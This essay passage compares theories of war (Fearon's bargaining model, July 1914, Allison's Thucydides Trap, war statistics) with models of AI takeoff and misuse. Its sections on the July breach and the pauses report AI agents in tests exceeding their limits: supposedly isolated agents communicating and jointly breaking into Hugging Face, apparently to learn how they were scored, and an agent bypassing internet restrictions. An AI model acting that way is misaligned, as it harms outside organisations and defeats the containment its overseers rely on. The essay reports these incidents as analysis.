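The political scientist Jonathan Kirshner disputes this step in *Rationalist Explanations for War?* (2000). He argues that experts with the same facts often disagree about how a war will go, even when none of them is hiding anything or reasoning badly, because war is too uncertain for only one set of odds to be rational. Fearon had already called it entirely plausible that analysts would differ over something so complex, but he counted this as a limit on their rationality and so left it outside his theory. The dispute is partly about the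 meaning of "rational", but it also affects whether sharing information can prevent war. Sharing secrets would end a disagreement caused by secrecy, but two governments whose judgements differ could open all their files to each other and still go to war.

Individual wars support both. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at even. The Japanese knew how much their army had improved but could not prove it without revealing how they planned to win. Britain also had a better idea of Japan's strength because it had seen more as an ally. This case fits Fearon's theory well. Lake (2010), in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, found a different pattern in the Iraq War. Washington and Baghdad had each deluded themselves, and private information was not an important obstacle. The bargaining model also left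 out the costs of governing Iraq afterwards and the domestic interest groups that contributed to the war.

In *Rigor or Rigor Mortis?*, Walt (1999) grants that formal models help prevent muddled logic and that Fearon's model clarifies how rational states can end up fighting, but he denies that its claim is new. Scholars had long known that governments keep secrets and that no higher authority enforces their promises. Both conditions also hold in peacetime, so they can't explain why a war breaks out in one year and not another. A model can also be consistent but false. Walt points to two formal studies of deterrence. One found that war was impossible without some form of uncertainty, and the other found that misperception was neither necessary nor sufficient for deterrence to fail. He concludes that a modeller can build a model to produce any result.

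Erik Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war between rational states but not sufficient. When the conditions hold, whether war breaks out is a matter of chance, and explaining why a particular war happened is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

### July 1914

Theorists of war have tested their ideas most often on the outbreak of the First World War. A Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne on 28 June 1914. Germany secretly promised to back Austria-Hungary, which sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July and declared war on the 28th. Russia ordered general mobilisation on the 30th, Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August, and by the end of 4 August France and Britain were at war too.

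In *War by Timetable* (1969), A. J. P. Taylor blamed the railways for the outbreak of the First World War. Germany expected to face France and Russia together, so it planned to send most of its army west by train, cross Belgium and defeat France before Russia was ready. Mobilisation led straight to invasion, which left diplomats no time once the trains were moving. On 1 August 1914 the Kaiser, believing that Britain might keep France out of the war, asked to send the whole army east. Helmuth von Moltke, his chief of staff, replied that nobody could improvise such a movement. The evidence is less tidy than Taylor's account, because Hermann von Staabs, who had run the army's railway section, later published a book arguing that the army could have been sent east.

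In *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War* (1984), Stephen Van Evera sought to explain the timetables by arguing that European soldiers and politicians greatly overrated attack, at a time when machine guns and barbed wire favoured defence. Each government believed that the side that moved first would win, so it hurried to mobilise and feared that its best chance was passing. This is close to Fearon's first-strike problem, except that the advantage was mostly imagined.

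In *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990), Marc Trachtenberg concluded that the leaders generally understood that mobilisation would lead to war, and that Russia's leaders ordered it because they already thought war was almost certain. If so, the timetables didn't trap anyone. Mobilisation was also still under political control. The Tsar cancelled general mobilisation with a telephone call on the evening of 29 July, although he gave in to pressure from his foreign minister and ordered it again the next day.

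Fearon agrees that the rush to strike first was not enough to cause the war. Europe had been at peace with the same weapons before July, and the military case for moving first became important only late in the crisis. He thinks it narrowed the range of possible bargains, but that bluffing contributed more to the war. Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador on 21 July that his country would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but Berlin had expected bluster and discounted the warning. The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, because the question would have shown how far Germany was backing Austria. The British foreign secretary may therefore not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July.

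Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) makes any single mechanism look inadequate as an explanation of the First World War. Clark asks how the war came about more than why, and traces decisions in Belgrade, Vienna, St Petersburg, Paris, Berlin and London. In several of these capitals it was unclear who controlled foreign policy, and a minister's position could change with the balance of factions around him. A model of two states, each with one set of preferences, can't represent this. Clark's critics reply that he spreads responsibility so widely that he understates the importance of Germany's choices. A full account also doesn't by itself show which details the war depended on.

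The rival explanations partly cover different periods of the crisis. Timetables can explain why there was so little time after 30 July, but not why Germany promised its support in early July. Where the explanations conflict, as Taylor's and Trachtenberg's do over what mobilisation meant, letters and minutes can support one side. Fearon's mechanism fits the evidence on bluffing, but one case can't show how often bluffing leads to war.

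### Twelve wars in sixteen cases

Studying many cases avoids that problem but creates others. The historian Thucydides wrote that the growth of Athenian power, and the fear it caused in Sparta, made war inevitable. Graham Allison calls this danger the Thucydides Trap in *Destined for War* (2017). He lists 16 cases since the late fifteenth century in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and counts 12 that led to war. An earlier version of his list had 11 wars in 15 cases.

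Critics such as the political scientist Steve Chan object to how Allison chose and coded his cases. Great wars are easy to find and historians have studied the rivalries behind them closely, whereas a rising power that caused no alarm leaves much less of a record. If the list has missed four peaceful cases, the rate of war falls to 60 per cent, and if it has missed twenty, to 33 per cent.

Even the famous cases are hard to code. Allison treats 1914 as a rising Germany challenging Britain. But many German leaders feared the growth of Russia, and on that reading Germany was the power about to be overtaken. He includes the 1941 war between Japan and the United States, though Japan's economy was a small fraction of America's. He counts the Cold War as peace, though Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones over Korea. Removing three of the wars as cases that don't belong would leave 9 wars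 in 13 cases, and then adding four missed peaceful cases would make it 9 in 17, just over half. Donald Kagan, a historian of the Peloponnesian War, doubted the original example too, because he thought Athenian power had not been growing in the years before that war.

Allison doesn't say that war is inevitable, and he uses the four peaceful cases to ask how states avoided it. That use of the list holds up against most of the criticism, but the 75 per cent figure doesn't, because it depends on the list being complete and its entries being comparable.

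### Choosing the historian

Few theorists who use historical cases work in the archives themselves, so they rely on historians, who disagree with one another. Ian Lustick, in *History, Historiography, and Political Science* (1996), warned that this lets theorists select, perhaps without noticing, the accounts that suit their theories. A historian who already believes that alliances cause wars will emphasize alliances, and a political scientist who tests a theory of alliances on that history is partly testing it against an account that already assumes the theory is true.

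A theorist can find a historian to support almost any theory of July 1914. Someone who thinks the war was an accident can cite A. J. P. Taylor's *War by Timetable*, and someone who thinks Germany wanted it can cite Fritz Fischer. Fearon quotes an earlier claim by Taylor that supports a different theory, that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. A reader could reconcile Taylor's two claims, but a theorist who needed only one of them could quote it alone. Fearon's account of the chancellor's deception relies on Luigi Albertini and Konrad Jarausch, but he also cites a German telegram from the time, which is harder to dismiss.

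Lustick thought theorists could still use history. They could say which school of historians they are following and why, look for claims that rival schools share, or treat the disagreement itself as something to explain. A theory is much better tested if it holds up even in the accounts of historians who dislike it.

### What theory is for

Gartzke's coin analogy also suggests an answer to the historians: nobody rejects probability theory because it can't predict the next toss. Fearon's model identifies a mechanism and implies that anything that makes war more costly widens the bargaining range. Scholars could check across many disputes whether wider ranges go with fewer wars. They wouldn't need to explain any single war, but wars are rare enough to make the check difficult. This answer doesn't help someone who needs to know whether the present crisis will end in war.

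Historians also have theories but often leave them unstated. Anyone who says that timetables caused the war implies that without them it would probably not have happened, at least not then. This is a claim about an alternative history that no archive records, and judging it requires a separate method. Critics such as Kirshner can at least identify the exact step they dispute in Fearon's model, which is harder to do with a 600-page narrative.

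Defending himself, Jomini agreed that war as a whole was an art, but he claimed fixed principles mainly for strategy and thought Clausewitz's scepticism went too far. Clausewitz would have replied that strategy was the worst place to look for such principles, because rules work better for tactics, where the means are physical and the results visible, than for deciding how to use a victory.

But Clausewitz thought that people who gave up on theory and put everything down to talent also exaggerated, though they were nearer the truth than the pedants. Nobody can think without ideas, he argued, and people acquire most of theirs. He wanted theorists to sort out what belongs together, explain what each means can do, and compare the results with military history. Studying this way would improve a commander's judgment in the field, where he has no time to consult a book and must decide for himself.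 This defence makes a theory hard to refute, since people can blame any failure on the commander. It needs evidence that commanders who study the theory decide better than those who don't.

### The distinct objections

A theory can escape some of these complaints and still be open to others.

1. **Convenient measures.** The theorist counts what is easy to measure and lets it stand for everything else, as Bülow did with his angle.
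2. **No reaction.** The theorist plans one side's moves and treats the opponent as a fixed target.
3. **False precision.** The theorist uses fixed values for quantities that vary, or that nobody can observe well at the time.
4. **No friction.** The theorist assumes that people carry out decisions as written and on time.
5. **Separable parts.** The theorist studies each cause alone and adds up the effects, although the causes interact and a small one can have large results.
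6. **One rational answer.** The theorist assumes that sensible people with the same information will agree on the odds.
7. **States as persons.** The theorist gives a government one set of aims, when factions, ministries and interest groups are competing to set its policy.
8. **Constant causes.** The theorist explains war by conditions that are also present in peacetime, and so can't say when it will come.
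9. **Several theories fit.** The theorist shows that a mechanism agrees with a famous case, without showing that rival mechanisms agree with it less well.
10. **Chosen cases.** The theorist draws a rate from a list that favours memorable outcomes, or that depends on disputable coding.
11. **Chosen historians.** The theorist takes the facts from accounts that already share the theory's assumptions.

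## Do the historians' objections apply to models of AI?

Historians distrust theories of war partly because war has few measurable regularities. AI has several, such as the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency, whereas generals have never had a comparable figure for morale. The objections may therefore be weaker against models of AI than against theories of war. They may also affect takeoff models and misuse models differently.

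### Counting what is easy to count

Clausewitz complained that theorists counted material forces and left out courage and fear. Takeoff equations also include only material things, such as chips, efficiency and researchers. The best defence of these equations is that *AI 2027*'s predictions about compute were mostly on pace, while its prediction that Beijing would merge China's AI companies into one project has failed so far.

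An older forecast, Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 looks like*, shows the same split. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They have no reason to flatter Kokotajlo, since they argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did. The essay's social predictions were mostly wrong even in direction, as Kokotajlo has conceded. Two forecasts involving the same person are a small sample, but in both, material trends were easier to predict than what people would do.

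Some limits may also hold regardless of what people feel or decide. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (June 2026), the Hoover Institution historian Niall Ferguson lists nine constraints on AI, including the number of advanced chip factories, the machines that print the circuits, and the supply of electricity. Even a frightened government cannot build a chip factory in a month. If a bottleneck like this determines how fast AI advances, a modeller can leave out psychology.

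But compute grows only as long as people pay for it. Ferguson's list also includes the capital markets, which may have to finance up to $9 trillion of investment over five years. A 10 per cent return on that would be $900 billion a year, which would require $2.7 trillion of annual revenue by the estimate he cites. Investors will put up the money only if they believe forecasts of what AI will earn. So the compute trend already depends on confidence, the kind of thing Clausewitz accused theorists of ignoring.

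The objection is stronger against misuse models, because they start from benchmark scores. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10 per cent of people taking the bar exam, which revealed little about whether it could practise law. They think the tasks that are easiest to measure are the least like professional work. Hacking benchmarks similarly don't measure an attacker's patience or nerve. For common crimes, the baseline number of attackers partly corrects for this, because it counts only people who were willing to try, but there is no such baseline for an attack that nobody has attempted.

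### Rivals who respond

The growth equation doesn't include opponents who react to each other. That is reasonable while the obstacles are technical, because technical obstacles don't change in response to an engineer's plans. Once a modeller adds a race, the model includes companies and governments that respond to each other and to what they expect each other to do.

Most of Ferguson's paper is about such responses. When Anthropic developed Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in widely used software, it gave more than 50 large organisations early access. OpenAI was not among them and quickly proposed a different approach. In May, Anthropic urged American policymakers to lock in a 12-to-24-month lead over China. Ferguson thinks Chinese leaders could reasonably conclude that waiting increases their risk of an American cyberattack. They might then try to take control of Taiwan's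 chip industry, perhaps by collecting customs duties on the island's imports. This is an example of Fearon's commitment problem, with AI shifting the balance of power.

Ferguson's evidence about Beijing's thinking is thin, consisting mainly of an article in which the head of state security calls for work on the risks of frontier technologies. But China could act on a belief about American AI even if that belief were wrong. Ferguson believes press reports exaggerated AI's role in this year's American strikes on Iran but still alarmed America's adversaries. A published takeoff forecast could do the same. A forecast that the United States will pull decisively ahead in 2028 would give China a reason to act in 2027.

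Responses can also change the shape of a takeoff curve. In the earlier example with *r* at 1.1, *A* reaches 1,024 after five years and becomes infinite after ten. If governments made companies stop for six months each time *A* doubled, reaching 1,024 would take nine and a half years, because it takes ten doublings with nine stops between them. *A* would also never become infinite, because the stops act like Ord's minimum generation time, except that a political rule imposes them instead of a technical limit.

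For misuse models, this is probably the most damaging objection. Murray and colleagues' networks leave out defenders' responses to AI, and the outcome can depend on whether attackers or defenders use an AI tool first. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and a tool finds the same 90 for anyone who runs it. The tool's benchmark score doesn't depend on who runs it first, but attackers who do so have 90 ways in, while attackers who run it after defenders have fixed those flaws find nothing.

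Experts disagree about which case is more common. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor note that automated tools have for years found flaws on a scale no person could match, and that these tools were free to everyone and became a standard part of defence. Ferguson cites the analyst Naveen Krishnan for the opposite view, that an attacker needs only one flaw while defenders have to fix them all, and that installing a patch takes longer than typing a prompt. The two views may fit different victims. Narayanan and Kapoor expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk because they lack the staff to defend themselves.

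### Governments and gangs as single actors

This objection doesn't apply to the equations, which contain no actors, but written scenarios usually treat "Washington" or "Beijing" as a single decision-maker. American policy in 2026 would be hard to write that way. The White House wanted to stop the states from regulating AI development, yet state legislators introduced about 370 AI measures this year, nearly a third of them in Republican-led chambers. On 21 May, the White House postponed an order on voluntary reviews of new models at the last moment, reportedly because the president's former AI adviser opposed it. The president signed a weaker version on 2 June. A scenario with a single American government might still get the general direction of policy right, but it would be harder to get the timing right.

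Criminal gangs have factions too. A misuse model that covers hundreds of gangs can average over their internal quarrels, but a model of a single terrorist group or spy agency can't, and one quarrel there could end the plot.

### Where the friction is

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that friction slows the adoption of AI. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building products, and both from the slower process of changing how people and organisations work. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because each improvement had to wait for more driving on real roads, where mistakes could kill people.

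Narayanan and Kapoor expect these limits to hold even if AI improves its own design, because they lie outside the AI. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* team disputes both the slow spread and the strict speed limits. For takeoff, the most important friction is inside AI companies, because a company that uses its AI to write the next one doesn't have to wait for hospitals or farmers to adopt it.

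Jon Lindsay's scepticism about military AI gives a reason to expect less friction in AI research than in war. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), he argues that AI works well when an organisation has plenty of good data and agrees on its aims, and that organisations at war tend to lack both. He lists eight conditions that favour automation, such as clear feedback and a task that doesn't change quickly, and finds nearly all of them hard to meet in war. AI research meets several, since experiments produce scores, past results are on file, and no enemy is trying to corrupt them. But methods change fast, and choosing a research question takes judgment. Even so, someone could accept Lindsay's argument about war and still expect AI to speed up a good deal of software research.

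The friction returns when a scenario moves from the laboratory to the battlefield. Lindsay recalls David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on President Reagan's missile-defence programme. Parnas argued that engineers could never test the software realistically, because the enemy could change its missiles on the day of the attack. Programmers used to fly out to Navy ships by helicopter to fix faults, but a missile war would last 30 to 90 minutes, too short for such repairs. Lindsay also expects opponents to move a conflict to wherever AI performs badly.

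This year's war with Iran roughly fits his argument. The Pentagon says it struck more than 2,000 targets in four days, with AI helping to analyse the data. Lindsay expected AI to be useful in similar intelligence work. But Iran then closed the Strait of Hormuz with threats, mines and a few drones, and American forces had not reopened it when Ferguson wrote in June.

Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* lists leaders who wrongly expected new technology to bring a quick victory, from Germany in 1914 to the United States in Iraq in 2003, and warns against expecting the same from a partial lead in AI. The writer of a takeoff scenario can reply that superintelligence would be a much larger lead than any of these, but still has to explain how that lead would turn into political control. The United States was vastly stronger than the Taliban, but the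 Taliban outlasted it in Afghanistan, partly because most wars are limited and the stronger side will sacrifice only so much to win.

Attackers often face less friction than armies or companies. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, since a criminal doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change its habits. But some crimes still involve more friction than others. Unlike someone sending fraudulent emails, someone planning a biological attack has to obtain materials and equipment and learn to use them.

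Physical bottlenecks also slow takeoff more than they slow misuse. Training a leading model takes scarce chips, but once a developer publishes a model, anyone can copy it. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with nuclear weapons, which need enriched uranium, and estimate that the most capable models are at most a few months ahead of those available to the public.

### Which past counts?

People who use history to argue about AI choose their cases as freely as theorists of war do. Ferguson compares the AI companies to five mafia families and people to the horses that engines replaced. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer electricity, aviation and self-driving cars.

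Ferguson and Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI with nuclear technology, but they draw different lessons from it. Ferguson counts about 12,300 warheads in the world and 436 working reactors, and fears that people will again put more effort into weapons than into civilian uses. Narayanan and Kapoor say nuclear power is the better comparison for accidents with civilian AI. Countries didn't race to build unsafe reactors, because the harm from an accident would fall mainly on their own people. But they explicitly exclude military AI, which would support Ferguson's argument most. The essay *AI is not normal technology* rejects the comparison with past technologies altogether, because AI's effects could be gradual at first but not stay gradual.

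Takeoff modellers also choose their cases, for example when they estimate research returns from chess or from computer vision. But a critic can replace one estimate with the other and see what changes, which isn't possible with a comparison to the mafia.

Records of misuse and accidents are incomplete in a different way, because they contain only what someone noticed and disclosed. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* warns that incidents may go unreported even under the European rules.

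### The July breach

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

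The cyber misuse models had no place for such an event, because no person intended the harm. In one of Murray and colleagues' networks, the number of attackers would be zero. *AI 2027* includes AI systems that work against their developer, but there the warning comes from the company's own staff. In this case, Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were involved. The scenario's AIs also mostly act together, while about 500 of the agents in July took no part. The closest match is Mengesha and colleagues' planning question about an unreleased model that copies itself to rented computers.

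The breach fits poorly with two of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims. They predicted that agents trained to pursue a single goal would be more "ineffective" than "dangerous" in open-ended settings. They also argued that a system that took its instructions too literally would fail early tests and so never be trusted with important decisions, but the July agents did their damage during a test. However, Narayanan and Kapoor also expected a company to shut down and redesign a system that behaved this way, and OpenAI did something similar.

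### The pauses

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

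The slowing was uneven. OpenAI began releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, and later that month announced a broader pause covering training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had also dropped a release planned for October. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and it does not appear to have announced a restart by 7 October.

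In June, Ferguson wrote that the only constraints on the AI race were financial and physical. The pauses count against that claim, though his own list of constraints included public backlash. Competition still mattered, however. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would now do so only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Its August pause was narrower than the one it had originally promised.

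*AI 2027* includes a single vote on slowing down, and *AI 2040* includes an agreement between governments. Neither resembles a company that pauses, restarts, releases a model and pauses again within two months. In the growth equation, a complete six-week pause would delay every later milestone by six weeks, which is trivial compared with the years of uncertainty in the forecasts. Pauses would matter much more if they became a routine response to each advance.

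### Explaining it afterwards

News reports disagree even about the reason for the September pause. Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, traced it to a single training run on 20 September. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites.

The summer's events are consistent with all of the larger theories. People who fear superintelligence can point to hundreds of agents cooperating against their developer's restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor can point to companies withdrawing a faulty product, and Ferguson can point to a race that made everyone careless.

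More facts may not settle the matter. In *Why They Disagree* (2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to analyse 209 conclusions about existential risk from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. The two sides differed mainly over causes and forecasts, and rarely over present facts. Yann LeCun, for instance, argued that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough, while Roman Yampolskiy argued that an existential disaster allows no second chance. The July breach is consistent with both arguments, since Hugging Face did take countermeasures, but could do so because it had survived. Podcast guests aren't a representative sample of experts, but the finding fits Kirshner's view of why governments disagree about wars.

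A theory is harder to adjust if its author has said in advance what it rules out. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to write scenarios, but when asked about 2027 they say it will look much like 2025. They also predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Ferguson thinks one AI system already forecasts about as well as the best people, so that prediction could soon fail. His analogy with the mafia could have fit almost anything the companies did this summer. But his claim that only money and physics held them back was specific enough to test, and it turned out to be wrong within three months.

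## What can be inferred from few or no past cases?

An event that has never happened still provides some data, because a modeller knows how many chances it has had. Suppose it has the same probability *p* every year and the years are independent. The chance of getting through *n* years without it is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is high, a long quiet run is unlikely, so the length of the run limits how high *p* can plausibly be. Statisticians often draw the line where the run would have had only a 5 per cent chance. For large *n*, this gives an upper bound of

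$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

This is a bound. To make a best guess, a forecaster has to assume something about *p* before looking at the data. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace assumed that every value from 0 to 1 was equally plausible. Weighting each value by how likely it makes *n* quiet years gives an average of 1/(*n* + 2).

### Eighty-one years without nuclear use

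No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. For 81 years without use (*n* = 81), the upper bound on the risk is 3/81, or about 3.7 per cent a year, and Laplace's rule gives 1/83, or about 1.2 per cent. Over a decade, those rates imply a 31 per cent and an 11 per cent chance of nuclear use. The true risk could be close to zero, since a record with no events sets no lower limit. Another standard starting assumption, which gives more weight to values of *p* near 0 and 1, halves Laplace's estimate to 0.6 per cent a year.

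The calculation assumes that every year carries the same risk, so 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, counts as no more dangerous than 1995. It also assumes that the years are independent, but the crisis led the United States and the Soviet Union to set up a hotline in 1963, which may have made later years safer. Conditions have also changed, since one state had nuclear weapons in 1945 and nine have them now. If only the past 20 years resemble the present, *n* is 20, the bound rises to about 14 per cent and Laplace's estimate rises to 4.5 per cent.

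Near misses contain information that a count of zero leaves out. *Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 report from the think tank Chatham House, describes 13 cases since 1962 in which nuclear weapons came close to use. If each had a 2 per cent chance of ending in a nuclear strike, the average risk was about 0.3 per cent a year. If each had a 20 per cent chance, the average was about 3.2 per cent a year, and the world had only a 1-in-18 chance of getting through all of them. Counting near misses leaves almost as wide a range of estimates as a count of zero does, because nobody can measure how close each one was. For example, a false alarm that an officer correctly ignored could be evidence of luck or of a system that works.

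The most extreme events raise a further problem because only survivors can count them. Anyone who looks for past human extinctions will find none, however high the risk was. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom called this the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper of that name, and argued that it makes the historical record look safer than it should. The philosopher Teruji Thomas disagrees in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), and some arithmetic helps his case. If 1,000 planets had a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of extinction and another 1,000 had a 5 per cent risk, about 922 of the safer planets would still have inhabitants after 81 years, but only 16 of the dangerous ones would. All the survivors would see no past extinctions, yet nearly all of them would be right to think their planet is safe. The dispute, which philosophers have not settled, is about whether people should reason as if they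 could have been on any of the 2,000 planets.

Observer selection matters for a takeoff that would kill everyone, but hardly at all for most misuse, because an AI-assisted attack that killed fifty people would leave plenty of others to record it. The difficulty with misuse is the short record, which is about four years without a mass-casualty attack if we count from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The 3/*n* shortcut is inaccurate for so few years, but the exact 95 per cent upper bound is 53 per cent a year, and Laplace's rule gives an estimate of 17 per cent. If only the past year's models were capable enough to count, Laplace's estimate would be 33 per cent. Few people would believe these figures, because attacks on that scale were uncommon before AI. Misuse modellers therefore do better to start from the record of attacks without AI and estimate how much AI adds to the risk, even though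 that estimate is weak.

### When a few wars cause most of the deaths

A record with no events is an extreme example of a short record. A record with many events can also mislead if the few largest cause most of the harm.

The English physicist Lewis Fry Richardson found this pattern in war. In *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels*, published in 1960 after his death, he sorted quarrels from 1820 to about 1950 by the number of people they killed, from murders to world wars. The outbreaks of war looked random, as if each year had a small, roughly constant chance of a new one. The quarrels varied enormously in size, and the two world wars accounted for about 60 per cent of all the deaths, including those from murders.

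Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset later fitted one to the larger wars between states and found that wars at least ten times as deadly were about 30 per cent as common. Each tenfold range of war sizes therefore accounts for about three times as many deaths as the range below it, up to the limit set by the world's population. One more world war could change the average death toll for all wars severalfold, whereas one very tall person hardly changes the average height of a thousand people.

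This mattered in the argument over whether war is declining. Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that many kinds of violence had fallen over the centuries, and that the absence of war between great powers in recent decades was part of that decline. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb replied in *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts* (2016), which covers two thousand years of war. They estimated that the true average number of deaths per war is considerably higher than the recorded average, because the historical record is too short to include enough of the worst wars. They also found no trend in the intervals between the largest wars.

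Pinker discussed Richardson's work in his book. He had already told Taleb in 2012 that he never claimed a major war had become impossible, and that much of his evidence concerned other violence, such as homicide. Murders are common enough that a fall in the murder rate can be detected within decades, so Cirillo and Taleb's objection applies to only part of his argument.

Clauset's *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018) tests how unusual the peace since 1945 would be if the risk and severity of war had stayed constant. He simulated histories under that assumption, based on the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, and found that similar quiet stretches were not unusual. He estimated that the peace would have to last at least another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend.

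A simpler calculation helps explain why it takes so long. If enormous wars came once every 50 years on average, about one 81-year period in five would contain none. The chance of having no such war would fall below 5 per cent only after 150 years.

Clauset's result doesn't show that the risk has stayed the same, because a test that needs more than a century of extra data to detect a change could easily miss a real one. Cunen, Hjort and Nygård, in *Statistical Sightings of Better Angels* (2020), analysed 95 wars from the same source with a method that uses wars of every size, and found evidence of a shift towards less deadly wars, most likely around 1950. In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller separated how often states start conflicts from how far those conflicts escalate. He found that states used force against each other less often after the Cold War, but he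 saw no sign that a war, once begun, had become less likely to grow into a huge one. Huge wars cause most of the deaths, so his result offers little reassurance even if wars have become rarer.

The same problem affects estimates of losses from misuse. Suppose AI-assisted attacks cost a country $1 million in an ordinary year, but each year has a 1 per cent chance of a disaster costing $1 billion. The true average is about $11 million a year. A 20-year record has an 82 per cent chance of containing no disaster, in which case its average would be $1 million. If it does contain one, its average would be at least $51 million, so no 20-year record gives the right answer. The baselines in Murray and colleagues' cyber models come mostly from two or three years of data. In this example, a three-year record would have a 97 per cent chance of containing no disaster. Collecting data on more ordinary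 attacks from those years would not help, because it would contain little information about how often disasters occur.

### What is takeoff a case of?

Events comparable to AI takeoff are harder to identify than comparable wars. To estimate the chance of takeoff from the past, a forecaster first has to decide which events are similar enough to provide a base rate. This set is called the reference class, and different choices lead to very different expectations.

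New technologies might be a good comparison for AI takeoff. The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in trends such as bridge length, ship size and the power of explosives. In its 2020 account of the project, it listed ten events that each brought more than a century's worth of progress at the previous rate, including the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and a superconductor that chemists made in 1987. The list is good evidence that large jumps happen but poor evidence of how often, because AI Impacts looked mainly where it expected to find them. Whether a technology counts as a jump also depends on the measure. Nuclear weapons were a huge jump in explosive power per kilogram, but much less clearly so in explosive power per dollar. A single jump also differs from a takeoff, in which each AI system might help design a better one.

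Accelerations in economic growth have more of that feedback. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), estimated that world output doubled every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. Growth sped up about 250-fold in the first transition and about 140-fold in the second. Another transition of similar size would make output double every 9 to 16 days. Hanson said that his data only weakly suggested such a change, which is fair because there are only two past transitions to infer from.

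AI forecasters seem to have erred in both directions, so a forecaster who corrects for past errors would still have to choose which errors to correct for. Some older forecasts expected AI too soon. The economist Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 predictions for *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) and found that over a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. More recently, forecasters have expected progress to be slower than it was. Sarma and colleagues report that in a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. They also note that rewording the question can move answers by 10 to 15 years.

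Tom Davidson tried to turn several reference classes into one estimate in his *Report on Semi-informative Priors* (2021), written for the funder Open Philanthropy. He asked how likely AGI would seem to someone who knew when AI research began, and how hard other ambitious projects had been, but nothing about what AI systems could do. Laplace's rule starts from a 50 per cent chance of success in the first year, which is absurd for a project like this. Davidson replaced it with a first-year chance *f*, so that the estimate after *n* years of failure becomes

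$$\frac{1}{n+1/f}$$

If *f* is ½, this is Laplace's rule again. To choose *f*, he looked at classes such as technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, technologies that transformed society, and famous mathematical problems. His central value for *f* was 1 in 300.

Counting each year from 1956 to 2020 as one failed attempt gives the following chances of AGI by 2036.

| First-year chance | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
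|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 20% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 300 | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% |

The estimate depends more on the starting assumption than on the 64 years of failure. It also depends on what counts as an attempt. If each fixed increase in research effort and computing power counts as a new attempt, recent years contain far more attempts than the 1960s did, because both have grown so fast. Counting attempts this way doubled Davidson's central estimate to 8 per cent, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 per cent.

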